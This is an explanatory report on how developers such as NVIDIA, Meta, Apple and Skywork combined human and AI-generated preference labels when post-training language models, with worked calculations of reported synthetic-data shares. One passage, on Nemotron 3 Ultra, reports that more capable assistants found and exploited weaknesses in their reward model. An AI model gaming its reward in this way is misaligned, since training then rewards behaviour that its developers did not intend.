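# Human and AI-generated preference labels in post-training, 2024–2026: what model reports claim and what the claims show

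## What is a preference label, and who or what can supply one?

A preference label is a judgment that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude collect these judgments in bulk and train their models on them, so that the assistants give more of the kinds of answers that were preferred. At first the judgments came from people, mostly paid contractors. Developers now also get them from other language models and from automatic tests, which cost far less. Nathan Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook current to 2026, that the exact balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown.

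### Where the labels enter

A language model begins as a text predictor, and post-training is all the training that turns it into an assistant. Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, gives an example in its introduction. The raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, then adds unrelated facts about the governor of Florida and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same raw model, names George W. Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

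Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training comes next and is where preference labels are mainly used. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes its own answers to new prompts, the answers are scored, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 hired contractors wrote example answers for an SFT set of some 13,000 prompts. For a set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine model-written answers per prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each comparison gives a preference pair, which is a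 prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer. The chosen answer is only the one ranked higher, and both may be wrong.

A reward model is a language model modified to output a single number, the score. Training on these pairs adjusts the model until the chosen answer in each pair tends to get the higher score. The usual formula is P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is a curve that converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

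InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model scored every answer, and a penalty kept the assistant from drifting too far from its SFT version. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because people made the labels used to train the reward model. If a model makes those labels, it is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), or AI feedback for short.

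*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a simpler alternative without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. DPO keeps the formula above but replaces the score r with β·log(π/π_ref), where π is the answer's probability under the model in training, π_ref is its probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly.

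Some reinforcement learning needs no preference labels. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained their models first on example answers (SFT), then on preference pairs (DPO), and finally by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that last stage, the model earned a reward only when an automatic check confirmed that it had answered a maths problem correctly or followed an instruction.

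Describing post-training as a fixed order of stages is now a simplification. Llama 3 went through six rounds of post-training, according to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026). In each round, a reward model picked the best of several sampled answers, the model was trained on those picks with SFT, and DPO followed. Preference labels therefore shaped Llama 3's SFT examples too. According to Lambert's *Training Overview*, the last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, combined verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences. Several developers in 2026 train separate specialist models, more than ten for DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, then train one final model to match them all. A preference label used on one specialist affects the released model only through that specialist's behaviour, which makes any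 single percentage for the released model harder to define.

### One pair, five sources

Lambert's *Lecture 8* uses a prompt that asks for a description of the ocean in all lowercase. Answer A has no capital letters, and Answer B is almost the same description with ordinary capitals. A developer could get a label for this pair in five ways.

A human annotator can supply the label by reading both answers against written guidelines and recording a choice, often with a grade for how strong the preference is. Most annotators would presumably choose A here because it follows the instruction, but one who skims or cares more about the prose might choose B. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from NVIDIA, three to five people independently judged each pair on a six-step scale from "A much better" to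 "B much better", or marked neither answer as valid. NVIDIA kept the three judgments that agreed most. Comparisons are popular despite such disagreement because, as Lambert argues, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

A person can also choose an answer and then edit it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators chose between two answers, rated how strongly they preferred their choice on a four-level scale, and could then improve it. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. Annotators could rewrite the answer themselves or give the model feedback and have it revise the answer. When the model did the revising, it wrote the new words.

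A language model can take the annotator's place. This "LLM judge" is prompted with the question, both answers and instructions for comparing them. To train its reward models, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its LLM judges nearly the same guideline as it gave its human annotators, followed by up to eight worked examples and the pair to be labelled. The judges included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several open models.

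Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* describes Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, as the earliest documented large-scale use of AI feedback. People wrote a list of principles, and a model chose the answer that fitted them better. With early models, developers checked whether "A" or "B" was the more probable next word. Judge models now more commonly write out their reasoning before they choose. Many developers also supply a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a model writes for the particular prompt. A rubric for the ocean prompt might make lowercase a hard rule and vivid language a softer principle.

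A reward model can label the pair by scoring each answer separately, with the higher-scoring answer marked as preferred. NVIDIA used one to rank answers and filter out poor ones while building Nemotron-4 340B. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), this reward model scores helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the five scores are combined in a weighted sum. NVIDIA had trained it on about 10,000 human-annotated examples, so its labels extend patterns in human judgments to new answers. Labels can also pass through several models. A Skywork reward model, for example, learns partly from the choices of LLM judges, which their developers trained on labels of some kind.

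Finally, an automatic test can supply the label. Suppose a line of code checks for capital letters, and A passes while B fails. A is then preferred even if B is far better written, because the test checks nothing else. Developers can produce such pairs by prompting a model once with the constraint and once without it. In maths, a solution with the right final answer is preferred to one with a wrong answer. Either test could also serve as a verifiable reward, which scores one answer at a time and needs no pair or preference label.

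These sources are interchangeable in the training mathematics. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), a study of how annotators apply alignment principles, treats people, reward models and LLMs all as annotators. It defines each as a function that takes a prompt and two answers and returns −1 for the first answer, 1 for the second, or 0 for indifference. Neither the reward-model formula nor DPO has a term for who made the choice. A developer can therefore replace people with a judge halfway through a project without changing the training code, and an outsider who has only the finished pairs may be unable to tell.

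### Synthetic answers and AI labels

Each part of a labeled preference pair (the prompt, the two answers and the label) can come from a person or a model, regardless of where the other parts came from. The prompt, for example, may be a customer's question or one that a model wrote.

Synthetic data usually means any prompt, answer or label that a model produced. InstructGPT's 2022 comparison data was therefore partly synthetic, because models wrote the answers that the contractors ranked. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also combines model answers with human judgments. NVIDIA drew the answers from 17 models, using two different models for each prompt. For Nemotron-4 340B, NVIDIA also had a model write many of the prompts, starting from a list of about 3,000 topics, and mixed in questions from real users of a public chatbot site.

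Preference data can be synthetic without being AI-labelled. If models wrote all 200,000 answers in a set of 100,000 pairs and people made every choice, the answers are 100% synthetic but the labels are 100% human. The reverse could also happen, if an AI judge ranked two replies that people had posted on a forum. A human share, meaning the fraction that people produced, is therefore ambiguous unless the developer says whether it refers to SFT examples, prompts, answers or preference labels. A percentage for "alignment data" may combine several of these.

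RLHF and RLAIF differ only in whether a person or a model judges the answers. Constitutional AI counts as AI feedback because a model made the comparisons, even though people wrote the principles. In InstructGPT, a model usually wrote both answers in a pair, but the feedback counts as human because people compared them.

### What a label costs

The most obvious reason to replace human labelers with AI is price. As of 2026, Lambert puts the cost of a single piece of human preference data at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and a piece of AI feedback at less than $0.01. At these prices, labeling each of the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's comparison set once would cost from $33,000 to over $330,000 with human labelers and under $330 with AI.

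These figures are rough orders of magnitude. Lambert's example judge is GPT-4o, a 2024 model well behind current ones, and a judge that reasons at length before choosing will use more computing per label. But AI labels are getting cheaper relative to human ones, because human labour costs about the same from year to year while the price of a given level of model performance keeps falling. An automatic test costs practically nothing to run once someone has written it.

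Buying human labels also takes time and organisation. Lambert describes a typical contract of around $500,000 that delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks, with much of the early data unusable. The buyer has to write detailed instructions beforehand and have a training pipeline ready to use the results. Default contract terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data, which may partly explain why so little human preference data is public.

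People still supply some preference labels. According to Lambert, leading developers still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. Whether it trains a better model than AI labels do has to be settled by experiments, not by comparing prices. Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expect to add human labels as their operation grows. Some researchers have already tried sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model.

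## What did NVIDIA count when it called over 98% of its alignment data synthetic?

In June 2024 NVIDIA released Nemotron-4 340B, an open base model, together with an assistant and a reward model built on it. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* states that over 98% of the data used in the assistant's "alignment", NVIDIA's word here for post-training, was synthetic. More than half of the examples that seem to lie behind this figure are programming exercises for supervised fine-tuning, which carry no preference labels, so the figure does not appear to measure the share of preference labels that came from AI.

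NVIDIA's most exact version of the claim is that its pipeline synthesized over 98% of the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference fine-tuning. In the same sentence, NVIDIA reports using about 20,000 human-annotated examples. Half were for SFT, and the other half came from HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings that NVIDIA commissioned. NVIDIA used these ratings both to train the reward model and in the assistant's preference training.

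### Where the 98% comes from

NVIDIA does not show its division, but it does give the sizes of four training sets. They are 800,000 code examples for SFT, 200,000 general examples for SFT, 160,000 preference pairs for DPO, and 300,000 pairs for reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), NVIDIA's own variant of DPO. Together they hold 1.46 million examples. If the 20,000 human examples are among them, the human share is about 1.4%, and the remaining 98.6% fits the claim. Other groupings of the same sets give different answers:

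| Sets counted | All examples | Human examples | Human share | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sets | 1,460,000 | 20,000 | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| All except code SFT | 660,000 | 20,000 | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| DPO and RPO pairs only | 460,000 | 10,000 | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| General SFT only | 200,000 | 10,000 | 5.0% | 95.0% |

The last row assumes that all the human SFT examples went into the general set. That is likely, because NVIDIA grew the code set from a few seed problems by having one model repeatedly rewrite them and another check the solutions.

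Without the code examples, a synthetic share of over 98% would allow fewer than 13,200 human examples, but NVIDIA says it used 20,000. NVIDIA must therefore have counted the code examples, or something else of similar size. For preference data alone, the human share is 2.2%, so "over 98%" would be slightly too high. A single figure also hides a difference between SFT and preference data. Lambert judges that synthetic data has largely won out over human data in SFT, but that the picture is more mixed for preference data.

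All these shares assume that no example appears in more than one set and that the published totals include the human examples. The second assumption hardly matters, since adding the 20,000 human examples to the totals still gives 1.4%. The first is not quite true, because NVIDIA put 2% of the code examples, or 16,000, back into the general SFT set so that the model would not forget how to program. The two preference sets probably overlap much more, because NVIDIA describes the RPO set as having passed a less strict quality filter. If every DPO pair was also an RPO pair, there were only 300,000 distinct pairs, and the human share of the preference data was 3.3%. The human share of all distinct examples would then be about 1.6%, which still fits the claim.

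Counting repeated examples also raises the human share. The model trained on the general SFT set three times and went through three rounds of RPO. If each RPO round was a single pass and both preference sets contained the HelpSteer2 pairs, the human share was about 2.8% of training examples.

Besides the 20,000, NVIDIA mixed in parts of several public datasets, including FinQA (questions about financial reports) and WikiTableQuestions (questions about tables). People wrote many of the questions and answers in these datasets. NVIDIA does not say how many examples it took from them. If the 98% is right and covers all four sets, at most 29,200 examples were not synthetic, so up to about 9,200 could have come from such sources.

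A smaller NVIDIA dataset from the same period gives a rough check. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an SFT set of 100,000 conversations, most of them written by an early version of Nemotron-4 340B and by Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. It reports that about 93% of the set is synthetic, close to the 95% in the table for general SFT alone. The rest came from public datasets, several of which also went into Nemotron-4 340B. So NVIDIA's count for a general SFT set without a large block of generated code was well below 98%.

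### How the synthetic pairs got their labels

A "synthetic" pair in the Nemotron-4 data could contain a good deal of human work. The prompts included questions from real chatbot users and problems from GSM8K and MATH, two public maths collections. Models wrote the answers, and NVIDIA used three methods to decide which answer was better.

NVIDIA used automatic tests where it could. It checked maths answers against an answer key, and used a small program to check whether answers followed instructions such as "use three paragraphs". No person compared the two answers, but the maths labels depended on answer keys that came with the datasets.

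Most prompts have no such test. In early rounds, NVIDIA used an LLM judge to compare pairs of answers to these prompts. Such judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so NVIDIA ran each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and kept a pair only if the judge chose the same answer both times.

In later rounds NVIDIA replaced the LLM judge with its new reward model because the reward model was more accurate on the "Chat-Hard" category of RewardBench. This public test has 2,985 prompts and measures how often a reward model or judge prefers the answer already marked as better. On Chat-Hard, where the two answers are difficult to tell apart, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the judge 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

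This was a good reason for NVIDIA to switch, but it is weak evidence about LLM judges in general. In the RewardBench results that NVIDIA printed alongside its own, GPT-4o scored 70% on Chat-Hard and an April 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 75%. The reward model would have led the better of those by 12 points instead of 33. NVIDIA had also partly tuned the reward model to the test, because Wang and colleagues chose the weights for combining its five scores by searching for the best RewardBench result. That explains little of the gap, since using the helpfulness score alone lowered the overall result by only about one point. By 2025 NVIDIA had abandoned the benchmark. *HelpSteer3-Preference* objects that GPT-4 had decided which answer was correct for some of the Chat-Hard prompts, and that the best models already scored above 95% overall.

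The reward model did more than choose between answers. It removed low-scoring conversations from the SFT data, and where no known solution existed, it selected the DPO pairs whose chosen answer was good in absolute terms. In RPO, the sizes of its scores mattered too. DPO uses only the fact that one answer beat the other, and keeps pushing the two apart even if the loser was nearly as good. NVIDIA found that this led to overfitting and made the model "unlearn" good answers. RPO gives each pair a target:

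β·log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β·log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) ≈ η·(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The left side is the same quantity that DPO increases, with π and π_ref as before. The right side is the difference between the reward model's two scores, multiplied by a constant η, which NVIDIA set to 1. If the scores are 3.1 and 3.0, the target for the left side is only 0.1. If they are 3.1 and 0.5, the target is 2.6. Training therefore used how much higher the reward model scored the chosen answer, as well as which answer was chosen.

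### The people behind the reward model

NVIDIA trained this reward model only on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which humans rated every answer. Models wrote about 94% of those answers, and annotators working for the data company Scale AI wrote the other 6%.

The "10,000" is a count of pairs, each of which required many human ratings. Wang and colleagues had at least three people rate every answer from 0 to 4 on each of the five qualities that the reward model scores. When the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the answer. Each answer had 3.41 raters on average, and the dataset keeps the ratings from the three who agreed most.

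The final dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each, or 21,362 answers. With three raters per answer, that is about 64,000 assessments, and with five scores per assessment, about 320,000 individual scores. At an average of 3.41 raters per answer, people completed about 73,000 assessments of these answers alone. NVIDIA and Scale AI also threw out roughly half of all the annotations they collected, so if the 64,000 are the surviving half, people made about 130,000 assessments in total. Any of these numbers could be counted as "the human data", and the largest is more than ten times the smallest.

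The number of human-labeled pairs could also be lower. Wang and colleagues turned the training split of HelpSteer2 into preference pairs for a DPO experiment on another model. They took the answer with the higher helpfulness score as the chosen one and dropped ties, which left 7,221 pairs. If NVIDIA did the same for Nemotron-4 340B, the human share of its preference pairs was 1.6%, not 2.2%.

Whichever count one uses, the human ratings had far more influence than their share of the data suggests. NVIDIA says that the reward model ranked the majority of the preference data, which means at least 230,000 of the 460,000 pairs. That is more than 20 machine labels for every pair that people rated, or about 14 if the DPO and RPO sets overlap heavily. The human labels used to train a labelling model are its label ancestry. For most of the Nemotron-4 preference pairs, that ancestry leads back to about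 1,000 people in the United States whom Scale AI recruited.

The synthetic labels are not necessarily equivalent to human ones. If the raters shared a blind spot, the reward model could learn it and repeat it across the whole set, and adding more synthetic pairs would not correct it. The reward model also had little human guidance on some subjects. Wang and colleagues filtered out prompts containing code, because the raters lacked the expertise to judge it, and prompts in languages other than English. NVIDIA's synthetic prompts, however, included programming tasks. When the reward model ranked answers to those, it was applying judgments about ordinary English conversation to a subject its raters had mostly not seen. It may have done this well. It scored 94% in RewardBench's reasoning category, which Wang and colleagues describe as unexpected, though a benchmark score is different evidence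 from a programmer's opinion of the answers.

The LLM judge from the early rounds also had its own training data, as did Mixtral, which wrote many of the prompts and was the first model used to generate conversations and preference data. The 20,000 human examples include only those NVIDIA used directly, not the human judgments that shaped these other models.

### NVIDIA's reports after 2024

NVIDIA has described its preference training in several reports since then. Some of those descriptions give counts, but none repeats the 98% figure or gives a new percentage.

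After reporting the 98% figure, NVIDIA bought more human labels, especially from experts. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released in March 2025, contains 40,476 pairs, more than four times the 9,125 in its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference. Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions contributed. Much of the new work covered subjects that HelpSteer2 had left out, with 8,857 pairs about code and 8,063 in languages other than English. Another 4,918 are about science, technology, engineering and mathematics. NVIDIA required relevant degrees for those, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for the other languages. With three judgments retained per pair, the dataset contains about 121,000 human comparisons.

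Two months later, *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), on a family of reasoning models, listed 33,011,757 synthetic training examples, of which 66.8% were maths, 30.6% code and 0.12% ordinary chat. A human dataset the size of HelpSteer2 would equal 0.03% of that total. The synthetic examples are mostly example answers for SFT, though, and NVIDIA gives no comparable count of preference labels. For preference training, it took prompts from HelpSteer2, had the models answer them, and scored the answers with a reward model it had released in 2024. After two rounds of this training, which used a very small part of the data, the mid-sized model's score on Arena Hard, a test of chat quality, rose from 69.1 to 88.1.

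*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gives the clearest later count. It describes a reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs, about 10,000 from HelpSteer2 and 40,000 from HelpSteer3, so roughly 61% had human labels. The true share could be higher, because the set also includes in-house data and NVIDIA does not say whether humans labelled any of it. At least some of the remaining pairs needed no judge, because NVIDIA had set out to make one answer worse. It had a stronger model write a deliberately bad answer, for instance by giving it a slightly off-topic prompt, and paired this with a good answer from a weaker model. Using a strong model for the bad answer kept the pairs from being too easy.

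This 61% is consistent with the 98% because it describes the data that trained a judge, while the 98% describes the data that trained an assistant. The comparable figure for the 2024 reward model is 100% human.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from the same month, shows why a percentage is hard to give for newer methods. Its judge is a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about two answers before scoring them. NVIDIA trained Alibaba's Qwen3 model to reproduce the scores and rankings in a set of preference data. The judge gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. A perfect match with the data earns a reward of 0. The judge loses a point for every point by which it misses a recorded score or ranking, and 10 points if it breaks the required format. For example, if the recorded scores are 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and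 the judge gives 3 and 2 with a ranking of 3, its reward is −2.

NVIDIA trained the judge on some of about 140,000 votes from LMArena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, as well as on HelpSteer3 and a set of synthetic safety examples. It does not say how much of each it used. At most about 180,000 of the pairs had human labels. The judge's sources are now more mixed than in 2024. They include paid annotators, anonymous website visitors, synthetic safety data and whatever data Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

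NVIDIA had no fixed set of preference pairs to count when it used this judge to train the assistant. At each step the assistant wrote 16 answers to each of 128 prompts. Comparing every pair of answers would take 120 comparisons per prompt, so NVIDIA arranged the answers in a ring and had the judge compare each with the next, which takes 16 per prompt, or 2,048 per step. The judge would make about 41,000 comparisons in 20 steps, slightly more than the number of human-labelled pairs in HelpSteer3. Training for twice as long would double the number of AI judgments and leave the human data unchanged, so a synthetic share calculated this way would depend mainly on how long training ran.

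*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses Nano's preference-training data and the same kind of judge, a Qwen3 model trained with the HelpSteer3 method. But it compares every pair of answers to a prompt, instead of comparing each answer only with the next and the last with the first. For 16 answers, that would be 7.5 times as many AI judgments with no new human labels.

NVIDIA used more human data for the larger models in the series but did not give amounts. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it trained the judge on HelpSteer3, LMArena votes and "some more recently collected human preference data". The report gives a total for the SFT examples (over 7 million) but not for the new human labels.

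*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable assistants increasingly found and exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when it was smaller or less capable than they were. NVIDIA responded by training a larger reward model on more data, but again did not say how much more or what share was human. It built the new reward model on Ultra's own SFT version instead of Qwen3. That version had learned to chat partly from answers that an earlier NVIDIA reward model had picked as the best of several, so older human ratings may have reached the new reward model indirectly.

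The most recent report is *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026). NVIDIA trained a new version of the Ultra judge that reasons more briefly, and had it compare every answer with one fixed answer from Google's open model Gemma 4. The training mix "includes newly collected preference data", but NVIDIA does not give the amount and this time does not call the data "human".

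## Which developers report that people choose, edit or check the preferred answers?

Meta, Apple and the Chinese company Skywork AI are among the developers that report having people judge answers. Meta's annotators chose the better of two answers and sometimes rewrote it. Meta published an exact count of its human labels in 2023 but not in 2024. Apple's annotators ranked pairs of answers and also graded answers one at a time. Skywork's annotators checked labels that public datasets already contained, and models then checked millions of other pairs.

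### Llama 2 and its 1.4 million choices

Llama 2, released in July 2023, is a useful baseline because Meta documented its preference data in unusual detail. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 human comparisons, which Meta collected in 14 weekly batches. That is 35 times as many pairs as NVIDIA released in HelpSteer3-Preference two years later. At $1 each, the low end of Lambert's price range, Meta's comparisons would have cost about $1.4 million.

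Annotators wrote the prompts and chose the preferred answers. For each prompt, they picked one of two answers generated by different versions of the model, then rated their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". They could not declare a tie, so they had to pick an answer even when undecided.

Meta collected preferences for helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines for each. In the safety collection, annotators also recorded whether each answer was safe. Both answers were safe in 47% of the pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and in the other 18% the annotator had chosen a safe answer over an unsafe one. Meta left out every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, reasoning that people would also find the safer answer better.

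Meta collected labels weekly so that each new round of training had fresh comparisons. A reward model trained only on answers from an old version of the model can quickly lose accuracy on answers from a new one. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as Meta added annotators and they became faster. The last three batches make up 45% of the total.

The choices also became harder as the model improved, because annotators more often faced two good answers. The share of near-ties rose sharply, while the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. The reward model learned little from near-ties. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, it agreed with the annotator 80.7% of the time when the choice was "significantly better" but only 54.7% of the time when it was "negligibly better" or unsure, where chance is 50%. Annotators also agreed with one another less on close pairs. Since the largest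 batches came last, many of the 1.4 million comparisons are these harder and less informative choices. Even so, Touvron and colleagues found that more labels were still improving the reward model's accuracy when collection ended.

Meta tried to make use of the strength ratings by adding a margin, m, to the usual reward-model formula:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

In one version, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for near-ties. A 3-point lead normally gives the preferred answer a probability of about 95%, but with a margin of 3 it gives only 50%, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. The margin raised average accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons only slightly, from 62.5% to about 63%.

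Meta trained its reward models on its own 1.4 million labels and a sample of public preference datasets, including one of 33,139 comparisons called "Synthetic GPT-J". It stopped collecting human-written examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) at 27,540, after its staff compared 180 of them with the model's own answers and found the model's were often competitive. Meta concluded that its annotators could spend more of their time comparing answers instead of writing them.

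### Choosing and rewriting for Llama 3

Meta kept this method for Llama 3 in July 2024, collecting new human comparisons in each of six rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the breakdown of these comparisons by subject but not the total number. General English made up 81.99%, coding 6.93%, reasoning and tool use 5.89%, and other languages 5.19%. Without the total, people outside Meta can't tell whether Llama 3 used more human labels than Llama 2.

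A total number of labels would also need a definition, because one conversation could produce several. Annotators held conversations with the models, averaging 3.8 turns, and compared two answers at every turn. Meta then split each conversation into separate examples. It kept the four strength ratings but dropped the margin, whose benefit had shrunk as the data grew. Instead, it trained only on pairs that an annotator had rated "better" or "significantly better".

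If near-ties became as common as they had for Llama 2, this filter removed many judgments that Meta had paid people to make. Meta does not report the share it removed, and it is unclear whether the subject percentages come from before or after the filter. Meta trained the reward model on every available batch of the remaining labels, but used mainly the most recent batches for DPO. It therefore collected more comparisons than it used to train the reward model, and used fewer still in the final round of DPO.

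Llama 3's annotators could edit the answer they preferred, which produced rankings of edited > chosen > rejected. Meta says only that "a portion" of the preference data includes an edited answer.

A ranking of three answers contains three comparisons, but the annotator directly compared only the two original answers. The edited answer seems to have been ranked first simply because someone had edited it to make it better. It is usually fair to assume that an edit is an improvement, though a hurried one could introduce a mistake and still rank first. Editing can also remove an error that both original answers share, which choosing between them cannot do.

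The same document states that "most of our training data is model-generated", which is compatible with all this human work. Suppose an annotator asks for a packing list for a winter trip, and two models answer. The annotator marks the second answer as clearly better, and the pair goes into preference training with that label. Meta then reuses the prompt. The latest model writes between 10 and 30 new answers, and the one the reward model scores highest becomes an SFT example. A person wrote the prompt and labeled the preference pair, but models wrote all the answers and the reward model chose the one used for SFT.

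Some of Meta's preference pairs may not have had a human label. In its overview, Meta describes the examples for SFT and DPO as either human-annotated or synthetic, without separating the two stages. However, its detailed description of preference data covers only human comparisons.

For languages other than English, Meta does give a percentage, but it is for SFT examples:

| Source of multilingual SFT examples | Share | What people contributed |
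|---|---|---|
| Human annotations | 2.4% | Linguists and native speakers produced them |
| Data from other language tasks | 44.2% | Often the original text, such as exam questions |
| Answers picked by the reward model | 18.8% | The prompts, and the labels behind the reward model |
| Translated reasoning data | 34.6% | Little directly, since the originals were synthetic |

The 2.4% understates the human share of Llama 3's multilingual training because it leaves out human text in the older datasets and human prompts in the third row. It also doesn't measure preference labels. People judged all the multilingual comparisons, which made up 5.19% of the human preference data. Meta trained a separate version of the model mostly on non-English text to give annotators better answers to work with.

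Meta did most to replace human annotation in its coding data. It considered using human annotators to fix Llama 3's coding errors, but synthetic data was cheaper and did not depend on how well the annotators could program. The SFT data included over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. For about a million of them, a model wrote a problem, a solution and a set of tests, and Meta kept the example only if the solution passed. When a solution failed, the model saw the error message and tried again, which corrected about 20% of the solutions. The tests mattered because training the largest model on its own unchecked answers had not helped and could make it worse. Automatic tests thus played the role for code that the reward model played for general conversation, although people still compared coding answers for the preference data.

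### Graders at Apple

Apple's 2024 report on the models behind its iPhone and Mac features, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describes "a hybrid data strategy" of human and synthetic data. Human annotators ranked two answers to the same prompt and graded individual answers for instruction following, safety, factual accuracy and presentation. Apple kept these grades for training, so an annotator could supply a preference label and several scores from one pair. The report does not give the number of labels.

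Apple, like Meta, was moving from human-written answers to model-written ones. It found that in some subjects its own models' answers, when selected by its reward models, were as good as human-written ones or better. Maths was clearly suited to synthetic data because good solutions have to be written by experts, and the model kept improving beyond what they could easily supply.

For its next generation of models, Apple (2025) reports collecting "a large volume" of preference data, some about text and some about images, to train a reward model. The reward model then scored answers to general text and image prompts. For maths, and for science questions with images, Apple checked the final answer automatically, without preference labels. The human labels therefore affected instruction following and helpfulness much more directly than mathematical reasoning.

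Apple does not explicitly say that people made every label in this large volume. It reports giving random samples of the data to human graders, whose preferences differed on about 20–30% of the sampled data. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed at a similar rate, agreeing about 73% of the time. The disputed prompts in Apple's samples were usually subjective, difficult or obscure. Graders who had trouble rating an answer's helpfulness also had trouble agreeing on which answer was better.

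Because graders disagree in this way, readers can infer only so much from a label being called "human". For roughly a quarter of Apple's pairs, another grader might have chosen the other answer, and training on that choice would have pushed the model in the opposite direction.

Apple responded by changing which prompts it trained on. It built a second reward model, used only to select prompts, that predicted both which answer people would prefer and how helpful each answer was overall. Apple called it "cohesion" when the preferred answer also had the higher predicted helpfulness. From each group of prompts with similar meanings, it selected those with the highest cohesion. Compared with Apple's previous set of text prompts, the new set raised results on Arena Hard by 4% and overall satisfaction among human evaluators by 1.3–2.0%, depending on the region.

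The effect resembles that of Meta's decision to drop weak preferences. Both companies collected human opinions widely, then gave more weight to the cases where the opinion was clear. This makes sense because a reward model learns little from contradictory labels. But it also means that the most influential human judgments come disproportionately from questions on which people readily agree, rather than from subjective ones, where a person's view might seem hardest to replace.

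Apple's annotators also corrected the model's work when creating data to teach it to use software tools. An annotator gave the model a task and watched it call the tools. If the model made a mistake, the annotator could go back to any earlier point, correct the error and let the model continue from there. Each finished task produced a tree, with the corrected sequence of steps as the trunk and the abandoned attempts as branches. A corrected step and the failed step it replaced resemble a preference pair, but Apple describes the trunk as SFT data and does not mention training on the comparison.

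In 2026 Apple announced a third generation of models, which it trained with SFT and several stages of reinforcement learning. The training data includes synthetic data and "data obtained through dedicated studies", a phrase too vague to show whether people rated answers in those studies. According to *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*, an article on MacStories, a site that covers Apple products, Apple also refined the cloud versions with data from Google's most advanced models. If so, the judgments of Google's annotators may have indirectly shaped Apple's models.

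### Checking a small set and extending it to millions

Skywork AI instead asked people to find out which existing preference labels to trust. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of reward models, not an assistant. The team gathered 40 million labeled preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, but many of the labels were unreliable. Over 99% of the pairs contained prompts or answers that a model had written.

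Skywork put all the pairs that people had originally labelled into the first stage, which covered fewer than a million pairs on top of a starting set of 80,000. This implies that people had labelled at most about 1.1 million, or less than 3%, of the 40 million pairs that Skywork collected from public datasets.

The first stage ran through the following steps eight times:

1. Language models describe each pair. They note the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and what a good answer to this prompt should contain.
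2. Human annotators read some of the pairs and decide which answer is better. They may use search engines and other language models, but they must make the final judgment themselves. Skywork calls the resulting labels "gold". If an annotator cannot decide, the pair is dropped.
3. A reward model trains on "silver" labels, which come from LLM judges, and takes a test on the gold ones.
4. The software finds the gold pairs that the reward model got wrong or was unsure about, and looks for similar pairs that nobody has checked.
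5. LLM judges label these new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as worked examples. Each judge answers several times, and the software combines the results across judges.

Step 4 fetches more similar pairs for those that the reward model gets wrong or is less sure of. The number depends on p, the probability that the model gives to the correct gold label. It is 8 when p is 0.5 or lower, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, when p is higher. A pair that the model gets wrong brings in eight new ones, a pair with p = 0.6 brings in four, and a pair with p = 0.95 brings in one.

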